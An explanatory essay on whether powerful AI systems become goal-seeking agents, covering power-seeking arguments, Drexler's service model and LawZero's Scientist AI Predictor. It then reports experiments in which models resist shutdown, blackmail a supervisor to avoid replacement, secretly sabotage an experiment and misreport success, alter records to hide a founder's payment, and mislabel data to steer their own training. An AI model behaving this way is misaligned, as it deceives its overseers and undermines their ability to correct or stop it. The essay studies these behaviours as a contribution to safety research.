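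If a training record cannot prove that a network is a tool, it cannot prove that the network is an agent either. Grace describes a system made of a huge number of "if X, then do Y" reflexes that together reliably tidy a house. The system does not tend to look for new ways of getting a tidy house or to make itself more consistent, because none of its reflexes makes it do so. In 2022 she guessed that training was producing something closer to this than to a maximiser, but added that the systems of that time were not the ones people worried about.

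### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

If training does produce a system with a goal, the particular goal may matter little. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. Bostrom later listed such instrumental subgoals, which a system could pursue without valuing them for their own sake. As Drexler summarises it, the list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

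Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example of the reasoning, a machine can either allow someone to switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and pick one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to the four states. The highest score falls on the switched-off state in 6 of them and on one of the other states in 18. A machine that always goes to the state with the highest score will therefore stay on in three-quarters of the arrangements. With *n* other states instead of three, the proportion is *n*/(*n* + 1), so with 99 it is 99%.

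The theorem extends this to a large class of decision problems with a finite number of states. Roughly, suppose one choice leaves open every kind of long-run outcome that a second choice does, and more. If the machine gives enough weight to the distant future, then for any set of scores, the first choice is optimal in at least half of the ways of distributing those scores over the states.

The theorem assumes a machine that already follows the best possible policy for a score over future states, so it describes what many agents would do and cannot show that a tool will become one. It also counts all arrangements of the scores equally, whereas developers try to make some far more likely than others, including those in which stopping on request scores well. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation and showed that a similar result holds for any decision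 procedure that people can easily redirect by changing its goal. This later result covers more systems but still does not show which goals training produces.

Some writers have tried to supply the missing step with coherence arguments. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. It will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it will have the fruit it started with and less money. To be sure of avoiding such losses, it has to choose as if it were maximising a utility function. These writers conclude that very capable systems will be utility maximisers and will therefore seek resources.

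Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that coherence in this sense rules out almost nothing. Even a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function, one that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. Nobody can exploit the robot by its own standards, and it has no use for money or power. Getting from coherence to power-seeking requires the further assumption that the utility function concerns something like simple outcomes in the world, which is close to assuming that the system is an agent.

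Grace adds that a system that tries to repair its inconsistent preferences may not make them consistent. Suppose it ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that oranges rank sometimes above and sometimes below pears, so it lowers oranges to the same level as pears, but its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failed repairs may be rare. Her more general objection, which holds either way, is that any pressure towards coherence has finite strength, and nobody has measured whether it is strong enough to matter in a given system within a given time.

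In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a rational agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices this makes more likely. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. The second is on Bostrom's list, and the third resembles Turner's result. But Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on the list, which makes it harder to argue that the whole list follows from any goal. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe.

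Drexler questions whether practical systems have goals that would give them reason to acquire resources for the long term. A translation program's goal is only to translate the current sentence, and making the program more intelligent would not change that. The task ends in a second, so acquiring long-term resources would waste effort. He argues that practically all useful tasks have such limits or that people can set them.

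This reply is strong for translation but weaker for long assignments. Drexler himself reports a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess. Bostrom's software also had a time limit, and it still did better with more computing power. A coding agent with a week to complete a project benefits from staying in operation during that week. Limits on a task reduce what a system could gain from such subgoals but do not necessarily eliminate it, though very tight limits may make the gain negligible.

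### Competition

Even someone who accepts every reply so far could expect developers to build agents, because people may want them. Karnofsky had argued that tools are the natural form of software, since nearly all existing software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky thought this impression came from noticing only the small part of software that deals with users. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without human approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers make software ask for approval when it is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't.

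*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops this into an argument about speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of human review. If the AI becomes *k* times faster, then:

total time = 50/*k* + 10 minutes

If an AI takes 50 minutes to do a task and reviewing its work takes another 10, making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15. A competitor that skips the review needs only 5. Skipping the review would have saved a sixth of the time before the improvement, and now it saves two-thirds. However fast the AI becomes, a firm that keeps the review needs at least 10 minutes.

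The review may also become less useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people partner with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mainly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human errors, sometimes as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

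His example of YouTube shows that the change can happen without any new power to act. YouTube replaced a program that predicted the next video. The new program, trained by reinforcement learning, took account of the later effects of each recommendation. The lead author called the new program the largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". Users still saw only a list of videos, but the training had moved the program towards choosing content for its effects on people.

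Reviewing an AI's work takes time, but it also prevents mistakes. If one task in a hundred contains a mistake that would take 20 hours to repair, and the reviewer always catches it in time, then 10 minutes of review per task saves an average of 12 minutes of repair. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of very bad outcomes may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Grace points out that if systems close to utility maximisers tend to do things their users don't want, customers will prefer something more predictable, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she expects firms to choose more agency than would be best for society, because some of the damage will fall on other people.

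Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 at which the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within about 0.001. It needs roughly a thousand examples if they are picked at random, but only ten if it can choose them, because testing the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, and then became better than any human by playing against itself.

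The advantage is real, but the agency involved can be very narrow. A program that picks its next question chooses an action to get one more labelled example. This doesn't give it an aim that outlasts the search. Branwen also counts it as a kind of action when a network focuses on part of its input or computes for longer on a hard problem. By that standard, a modern translation program is already partly an agent, and the term "agent" no longer distinguishes the systems that people have trouble controlling.

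He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so an agent can do whatever a tool can do. If *V* is performance at some task, it follows that:

best *V* among agents ≥ best *V* among tools

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a developer has no assurance of getting either from training. Branwen mentions some of the conditions himself: the agent needs enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and a long enough horizon to repay the cost of exploring. He also notes that someone could accept the proof and believe that the two sides are equal in intelligence. And if *V* measures safety instead of performance, the same reasoning gives a second inequality:

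worst *V* among agents ≤ worst *V* among tools

A developer who cannot predict which member of a class will result from training has good reason to care about the second inequality as well as the first.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler offers the main alternative to a single powerful agent. He expects AI to become able to do everything such an agent could do, but as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks. These services include developing new services, so progress can speed up as AI takes over more of AI research, without any one system improving itself. The systems that develop a product remain separate from the product, which people can test before they use it.

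One of Drexler's examples is an engineering design system made of separate components. One component talks with the client about what she wants, another turns her description into a technical specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. The client or a regulator then reviews the designs that pass. Together, the components could produce better designs than any human engineer, although none has the task of improving itself or bringing about a particular future for the world. Drexler also includes agents in this scheme, as one kind of product that people can build for a particular job and keep stable.

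Drexler also answers the argument from competition. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions in missile defence and high-speed trading, where a slow decision loses. But speed matters much less in setting strategy. A government that revises its military strategy over several years loses nothing by spending ten minutes, or ten weeks, on human review. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and Drexler expects senior people to want to keep their authority. This is a convincing argument that they will keep formal authority, but it is less reassuring if they approve options they cannot evaluate, or if thousands of quick tactical decisions leave them with little to choose between.

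Drexler acknowledges that the advanced services he proposes would make it easier to build the dangerous kind of agent, and he thinks someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. He says more work is needed on whether interactions among limited services could produce agent-like behaviour. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

He expected broad ability to come mainly from combining specialised systems, but companies now train a single large model on text of every kind and use the same weights to translate, write software and give advice. This doesn't refute him, because he defines a service by what it does, not by how engineers build it. A general model that answers separate, short requests still fits his description, but an unattended agent with a long assignment and wide permissions fits it much less well. Measuring how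 far firms are moving towards such agents requires usage data.

### No guarantee, and no inevitability

The four arguments depend on each other. The power-seeking theorem applies only to a system that already pursues a long-term goal. Planning inside a tool could create such a system, and so could training, but neither argument includes an estimate of how likely this is. Competition gives people a reason to build agents deliberately and to remove the reviewers who might catch a tool going wrong, but it doesn't make a system's goals worse.

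No one can guarantee that people will control every AI built and trained as a tool, however capable it becomes, if there is even one credible way for that control to fail. The CoinRun networks show that training can instil a different goal from the one the developers rewarded, and simple arithmetic is enough to show the incentive to cut out human review. The opposite claim, that every sufficiently capable system will act as an agent, is just as general, so a single very capable system without goals of its own would refute it. Drexler's translator is a candidate, though a narrow one, and LawZero is trying to design a much broader one.

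## The formal case for a capable system without goals of its own

LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is built around a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In terms of the three pillars of agency that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, the design aims for high intelligence, few affordances and no goals. In mid-2026 a team led by Yoshua Bengio published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a long mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to make the Predictor dangerous. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The paper reports no experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on how believable those assumptions are.

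### Keeping claims apart from facts

A language model's answer to a question is roughly what some person might have written, so it may be false or reflect the writer's aims. Bengio's team would therefore rewrite the training data so that every record is either a factual observation or a "communication act". A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven mathematical result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

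For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The rewritten data would state only that this claim appeared in the Society's list of frequently asked questions in 2025. That statement is true even though the claim is false, and the Predictor's task is to explain why somebody made the claim.

Most of what people want to know about politics or psychology is available only as communication acts, meaning claims that someone has made. So whenever the Predictor has to account for someone claiming *x*, the training procedure also makes it assign a probability that *x* is true. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes other possible explanations in ordinary sentences, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Bengio said that the verified facts mainly teach the network the factual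 format. People can then use that format to ask about subjects that have no verified facts.

The paper assumes that the format carries over from mathematics to human affairs. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, could imagine it generalising well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expected a failure to show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be safe, but a network can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject. The paper argues only that such cases become rare with enough training.

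### Approximating a posterior

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The reasoner starts with a prior, *P*₀, which spreads belief over possible causal accounts of the world and favours those with short descriptions. It then takes into account the whole dataset, *D*ₙ. The posterior probability of a statement *y*, given some context *x*, is:

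*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Suppose a thousand web pages claim that a herb cures colds. The herb may work, or its sellers may have written the pages. The two explanations seem equally likely and account for the pages equally well. Three trials then show no benefit. If a trial has a 20% chance of showing no benefit when the herb works, and a 90% chance when it doesn't, the probability that the herb works falls to 0.2³ / (0.2³ + 0.9³), or about 1%. A system that imitated the pages would still recommend the herb.

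Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a model of the whole world. The Predictor, *Q*, is a neural network that approximates the posterior. Its developers train it with a loss (a measure of error) that is zero only when *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question. The paper calls the posterior honest because it has no separate policy about what to report, though it can still be mistaken if the data are poor.

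### Withholding dangerous answers

Users don't get the Predictor's output directly. A scaffold first asks for the probability of the user's statement, then asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event *H* is if it releases that answer and how likely *H* is if it stays silent. The designers choose *H* and describe it in ordinary language. The scaffold calculates:

rise in risk = logit *Q*(*H* | release the answer) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold it)

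The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail checks whether the rise reaches a chosen threshold, and if it does, the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm about 42 times, from 1:99 to 30:70. That is a rise of 3.7 in the logit, and the scaffold withholds the answer.

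The calculation assumes that not answering is the safe option. That is reasonable for a question about toxins, but not for one from a doctor with a dying patient. The paper leaves cases like the doctor's to separate analysis.

### Training without regard to consequences

None of this would help much if training gave the Predictor an incentive to shape events. The paper's main safeguard against that is "consequence-invariance". Training may score the Predictor only on how well its probabilities fit the fixed dataset. It must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor based on the effects its answers would have once people use them.

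This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes. If developers rewarded a forecaster whenever its forecasts came true, training would favour influencing events as much as predicting them. Less obviously, the same restriction rules out saving several versions of a network and keeping the one that proved most accurate after release. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, an ability the guardrail requires.

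The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Let σ*Q* be the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* answers its rearranged version. A loss *J* is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ:

*J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*)

An objective that secretly favoured heads would give different scores to *Q* and σ*Q*, so it would fail the test.

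The paper illustrates the idea with a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. If a Predictor that treated up and down symmetrically pulled the number towards 5, it would have to pull it just as strongly towards −5 from the mirrored position, so it couldn't drive the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection is stronger when more symmetries move the outcome in question, but the paper does not analyse how many exist in realistic cases.

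The rule also leaves a practical gap because it applies only to a single training run, and developers may add what happened after release to the data for the next one. If a company trained a series of Predictors and kept the approach whose answers sold best, it would be selecting for consequences between runs, even if every run obeyed the rule.

### The safety bound

The central result, Theorem 5.26, concerns Predictors that are "dangerous" in a precise sense. Consider everything a guarded Predictor would release over its whole deployment. The Predictor is dangerous if this raises the logit of *H* by more than a limit that the designers set, compared with releasing nothing. The theorem is:

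P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor at step *t*) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

To define the two quantities on the right, the paper sorts Predictors into narrow "loss bands", each containing Predictors with nearly equal loss.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R*_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the weights are random, before training |
| *C*_bad | The largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors within a band |

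At any step, the trained Predictor falls into some band, and the chance that it is dangerous, given its band, is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound. If *R*_shell were one in a trillion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. With the same *R*_shell and a *C*_bad of a trillion, the bound would be 1 and would give no information. According to the paper, neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

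Under the theorem, safety depends on two premises: that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar loss, and that training does not steer towards them. In the interview Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio described the chance that the system would achieve a difficult and harmful goal as astronomically small. The published theorem supports this only if both premises hold by a very wide margin.

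The definition of "dangerous" also limits what the bound means, because the paper measures the rise in risk by the ideal posterior, *P*ₙ, rather than by what would actually happen. If the data were misleading about some poison, a Predictor that faithfully reproduced the posterior could count as safe while helping people make it. The paper also has to assume that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, because many small risks can accumulate. If each answer raised the logit by 0.01 and the effects added up, a thousand answers would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000.

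### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

The argument for rarity is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, over 100 critical conversation turns each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

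A smaller calculation with invented numbers shows how much the probability of disaster depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a disaster requires 20 wrong safety judgments, each with a probability of one in ten. If they are independent, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose one Predictor in a thousand has a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise one family of poisons, that causes all 20 mistakes. The probability is then at least 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times as high. The theorem would still hold, but *R*_shell would be far too large for the bound to be reassuring.

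Errors with a common cause are a realistic worry because a neural network uses the same internal features to answer many related questions. As a partial defence, the paper requires a substantial share of the training questions to concern harm. A broad blind spot would then raise the loss and move the Predictor into a different band, but a narrow one might barely raise the loss. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous errors can cease to be rare if they lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

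Another possible common cause is the mesa-optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described, a network with an internal objective. The paper argues that such a network would either reveal its aims in explanations that people can inspect or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the paper argues is rare. But it concedes that a network might hold beliefs that it never expresses in sentences. The paper claims only a partial solution to the problem of uncovering such beliefs, which researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge".

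The matter would be difficult to settle by measurement. Networks with random weights are almost never accurate, so researchers can't estimate what share of accurate networks are dangerous just by generating random networks and counting. The paper suggests that testers search for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

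### Whether training steers towards them

The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training rewards a close fit to the data, and nothing in that signal favours dangerous Predictors. Training would drift towards them only if being dangerous happened to be connected with something the training process does respond to.

The CoinRun networks in the previous section give reason to doubt that such accidents are negligible. Their training scores did not favour the end of the level over the coin, yet the networks often ran past the coin. The comparison is limited because those networks learned by reinforcement learning, which Bengio's team forbids, and because running to the right is much simpler than coordinated deception. But the CoinRun result shows that training can consistently favour one behaviour among several that it scores equally.

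In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that adding random noise during training helps secure the guarantee. The later paper lists the effect of noise on *C*_bad as a question for future research. It also suggests testing whether the quantities that guide training, such as the size of the adjustments to the weights, predict which Predictors within a loss band are dangerous. If they do, *C*_bad may be large.

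Readers who reject this premise can rely on a simpler result in the paper. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as a guarded posterior would be. This result does not use *C*_bad, but it holds only in the limit, which no real Predictor would reach.

### Earlier oracles and predictions that make themselves true

The Predictor follows many earlier proposals for oracles. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to confine an oracle or shape its motives, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle with goals could use even its answers to influence people.

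Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier proposals for an oracle had a huge flaw, because they involved training it by rewarding good predictions. An oracle that aimed to predict well indefinitely might lie now to obtain more computing power later. It might even encourage people to kill each other, since a world without people would be easier to predict. He proposes training only on past data, so that future accuracy is never a goal.

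This is fair to some earlier proposals but not all. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had already suggested a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when a device erases its answer before anyone reads it. Since an unread answer can't influence events, the oracle gains nothing from manipulation. Bengio's team achieves something similar with a different design, which doesn't depend on regularly discarding answers.

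Forecasts that affect what they forecast are a problem even for a system without goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. An AI that people trusted could similarly affect an election just by publishing its forecast.

Suppose a candidate will have a 90% chance of winning if the AI announces 90%, because donors will flock to her, and a 50% chance if it announces 50%. Either forecast would be correct. Forecasts are often scored by squared error, and a correct forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for 50% and 0.09 for 90%. Training an AI to lower its average error on the real results would therefore favor announcing 90%, which would help decide the election.

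In Bengio's design, the Predictor instead answers a question that already includes the announcement: how likely is she to win if the system announces *q*? The scaffold then looks for a figure that remains correct after its release:

*q* = *Q*(she wins | the system announces *q*)

There may be several such figures, as in this example, or none. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can pick the figure that comes closest to qualifying. This takes the choice away from the network's weights, which makes the system easier to control. But whoever writes the rule gains some influence over the election. In a contested case, it may be better to withhold the forecast.

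### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns hidden goals in the Predictor. LawZero says the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems. The guardrail is meant to block a question about making poison, but the theorem does not prevent an owner from removing the guardrail or defining harm very narrowly. LawZero also says the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

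The paper also does not supply or test a program for rewriting the data, though it states what a correctly rewritten dataset must look like. Such a program would have to process an enormous amount of text and decide which scientific results count as observations and which as claims. The paper allows for rare errors in the rewriting but leaves systematic attacks on it to later work. It also leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when several Predictors interact.

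The most important omission for the debate between Karnofsky and Tallinn is what happens when someone turns the Predictor into an agent. Bengio's team is trying to build roughly the prediction function that Karnofsky assumed his program would have. But Tallinn's "master" program would still be possible. It could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the most promising one.

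Bengio himself wants to build an agent from the Predictor, with safeguards. He told 80,000 Hours that he first wants companies to use the Predictor as a guardrail around their existing agents, and that building the new agent is the next step. He sees a danger in training an agent separately from its guardrail, because the agent may find plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. Even if a guardrail wrongly passes only one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that tries a thousand such plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each plan's chance of passing is independent.

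Bengio's remedy is to train both parts together in one network, have the network estimate its own uncertainty, and keep the agent away from plans the guardrail is unsure about. He said the mathematics behind the Predictor extends to such an agent, but the published theorem does not cover it, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. Bengio does not claim that good design would be enough. He said someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". He also considers a dictatorship built on AI probably more likely than an unintended loss of control.

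### Cost and competitiveness

A sound design would protect few people if nobody could afford it or it performed much worse than ordinary agents. Bengio doesn't expect Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than current models, because it would use the same kinds of network, much the same raw text and the same basic training methods. Using it as a guardrail would mean building an additional system, which Wiblin suggested would roughly double the computing cost if it were equally capable. Bengio agreed that this was about right, but thought a guardrail specialised in predicting harm might need less computing.

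Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be *more* capable than a conventional model of the same size. He argues that a network that learns causes will cope better when circumstances change, because the causes stay the same. He disputes the argument that agents will pull ahead by choosing what to learn from. A good Predictor, he says, can calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, and it can learn from records of what other agents did. In the paper, the scaffold runs searches and other tools. These are reasonable answers about knowledge, but they don't show that such a system would match a model that had practised millions of tasks by reinforcement learning.

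Another reason for Wiblin's scepticism was that companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too absorbed in small improvements to their current methods. These reasons may explain why companies had ignored the proposal, but they aren't evidence that it works.

He described two kinds of experiment that could supply some. In one, LawZero would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion weights) from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of conventional models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would further train a large existing model with the new objective and rewritten data. This would be much cheaper than starting again, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

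Bengio said that most open-weight models scored lower on benchmarks after his team gave them even a little further training, whatever the training was. He suspects the original developers had fitted those models too closely to the tests. The drop in scores makes it harder to tell whether Scientist AI training reduces a model's real ability.

At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio thought that hundreds of millions would pay for a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, which would have to come from companies, governments or larger donors. He expected that early versions would not meet all the conditions of the theorem, but thought they would probably be safe enough to use as guardrails and could allow time to build a version that did.

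## Experiments on models trained to follow instructions

LawZero has not yet trained a full-scale Predictor, but companies have trained many language models to follow instructions, and researchers have tested how reliably those models do so. They typically give a model an invented job in a scaffold, add a reason to depart from its instructions, and count how often it does. In the best tests, they also run the job without that reason and compare the two rates to see whether the reason mattered.

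### Goals that conflict with orders

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in roles such as managing a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models. Anthropic reported 96% for its Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

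In that version, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. When Anthropic removed both this conflict and the threat of replacement, the models behaved as instructed.

According to Fortune (2025), the researchers took the similar results across companies as a sign of a general risk rather than a quirk of one company's training. But Anthropic emphasised that it had limited the models' choices to force a decision. So the study shows that training models to follow instructions doesn't rule out blackmail, but it doesn't show how common blackmail would be in a real office.

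Claude Opus 4's written reasoning is evidence against another objection, that the models may have recognised a test and played along. It blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs in which it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. Later Claude models did much better in the same scenario, perhaps partly because they recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that represents being tested.

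They also looked for new failures in models from six developers. An AI auditor played the people and simulated the workplace, and another model classified what happened in each of 20 runs per tested model. In one scenario, the project lead at an AI company had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment that would remove features connected with introspection from a model. In another, a founder closing his startup wanted help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an assistant found signs that its company was misreporting a safety result, and the company's leaders told the assistant to drop the matter.

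| Model | Overrode the research team (secretly) | Altered the founder's records | Leaked confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5 (0) | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 (0) | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 (11) | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 3 (0) | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 8 (0) | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 11 (1) | 17 | 0 |

Each number is a count out of 20 runs. Most models that overrode the research team told the team what they had done, but Gemini often didn't. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini made the experiment ineffective, reported a success, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly.

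A perfectly obedient tool would score 0, 20 and 0 in this table. Grok 4.3 comes closest, so it was also among the models most helpful to a founder deceiving his investors. This is Karnofsky's worry about a tool that gets its user whatever he wants. GPT-5.5 hid the payment in some runs, and in at least one it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. Both behaviors go against OpenAI's published rules, which tell the model to refuse such requests and not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality.

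The leaking scenario also shows that a ban on outside contact may achieve little. When the scaffold blocked an email from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside reviewers, the model gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a question for her to post, though it repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act. None of this counts as a leak in the table, because a person posted the question.

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the developers. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the research scenario against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario in which it would fail. The samples are also small. A result of 8 runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 61%, and a result of 0 out of 20 with a rate as high as 16%. Gemini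 wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

### Answers that depend on their consequences

In their cleanest experiment, which involved no emails or workplaces, Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 records in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Each model had to label whether the Claude model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

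The researchers then varied the prompt's description of how the labels would be used. In the standard version, developers would use records labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse in this way. In the reversed version, they would train against records labelled "compliant". A third version didn't mention this training. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts under the standard version, 27.8% under the third version and 16.7% under the reversed version. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% under the standard version to 3.3% under the reversed version.

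This is close to Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency, because the labels changed when only the consequences did, while the records and the correct answer stayed the same. The judge could only output a label, so it would count as a tool under Karnofsky's test.

Some of the errors have a more innocent explanation, which is that several models reasoned that a refusal complies with a higher set of rules, such as the developer's guidelines. But every version was equally ambiguous in this way, so the ambiguity can't explain the difference between them. Stricter wording reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, while the share of its responses without a valid label rose to 75.6%, mostly because it refused to choose. Refusing is acceptable because the people running the system can see it. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, but Claude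 Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time under the standard version.

Under the original wording, the error rates of models from other companies ranged from 1.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 14.4% (Kimi K2.6). Lynch and colleagues caution that they chose subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views and that the refusing model was itself a Claude model. The gap between Claude and the other models could still lend some support to the tool position. Anthropic trains Claude to act on a set of values and to object when it disagrees, whereas OpenAI's rules forbid a model to pursue additional goals. If the gap persisted with a fairer choice of subjects, it would suggest that companies can make a model's conduct somewhat narrower by training for it.

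### Shutdown before a task is finished

A controllable system has to stop when told to. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the system down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

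That version gave the models no reason to prefer shutdown to the task. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Adding that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

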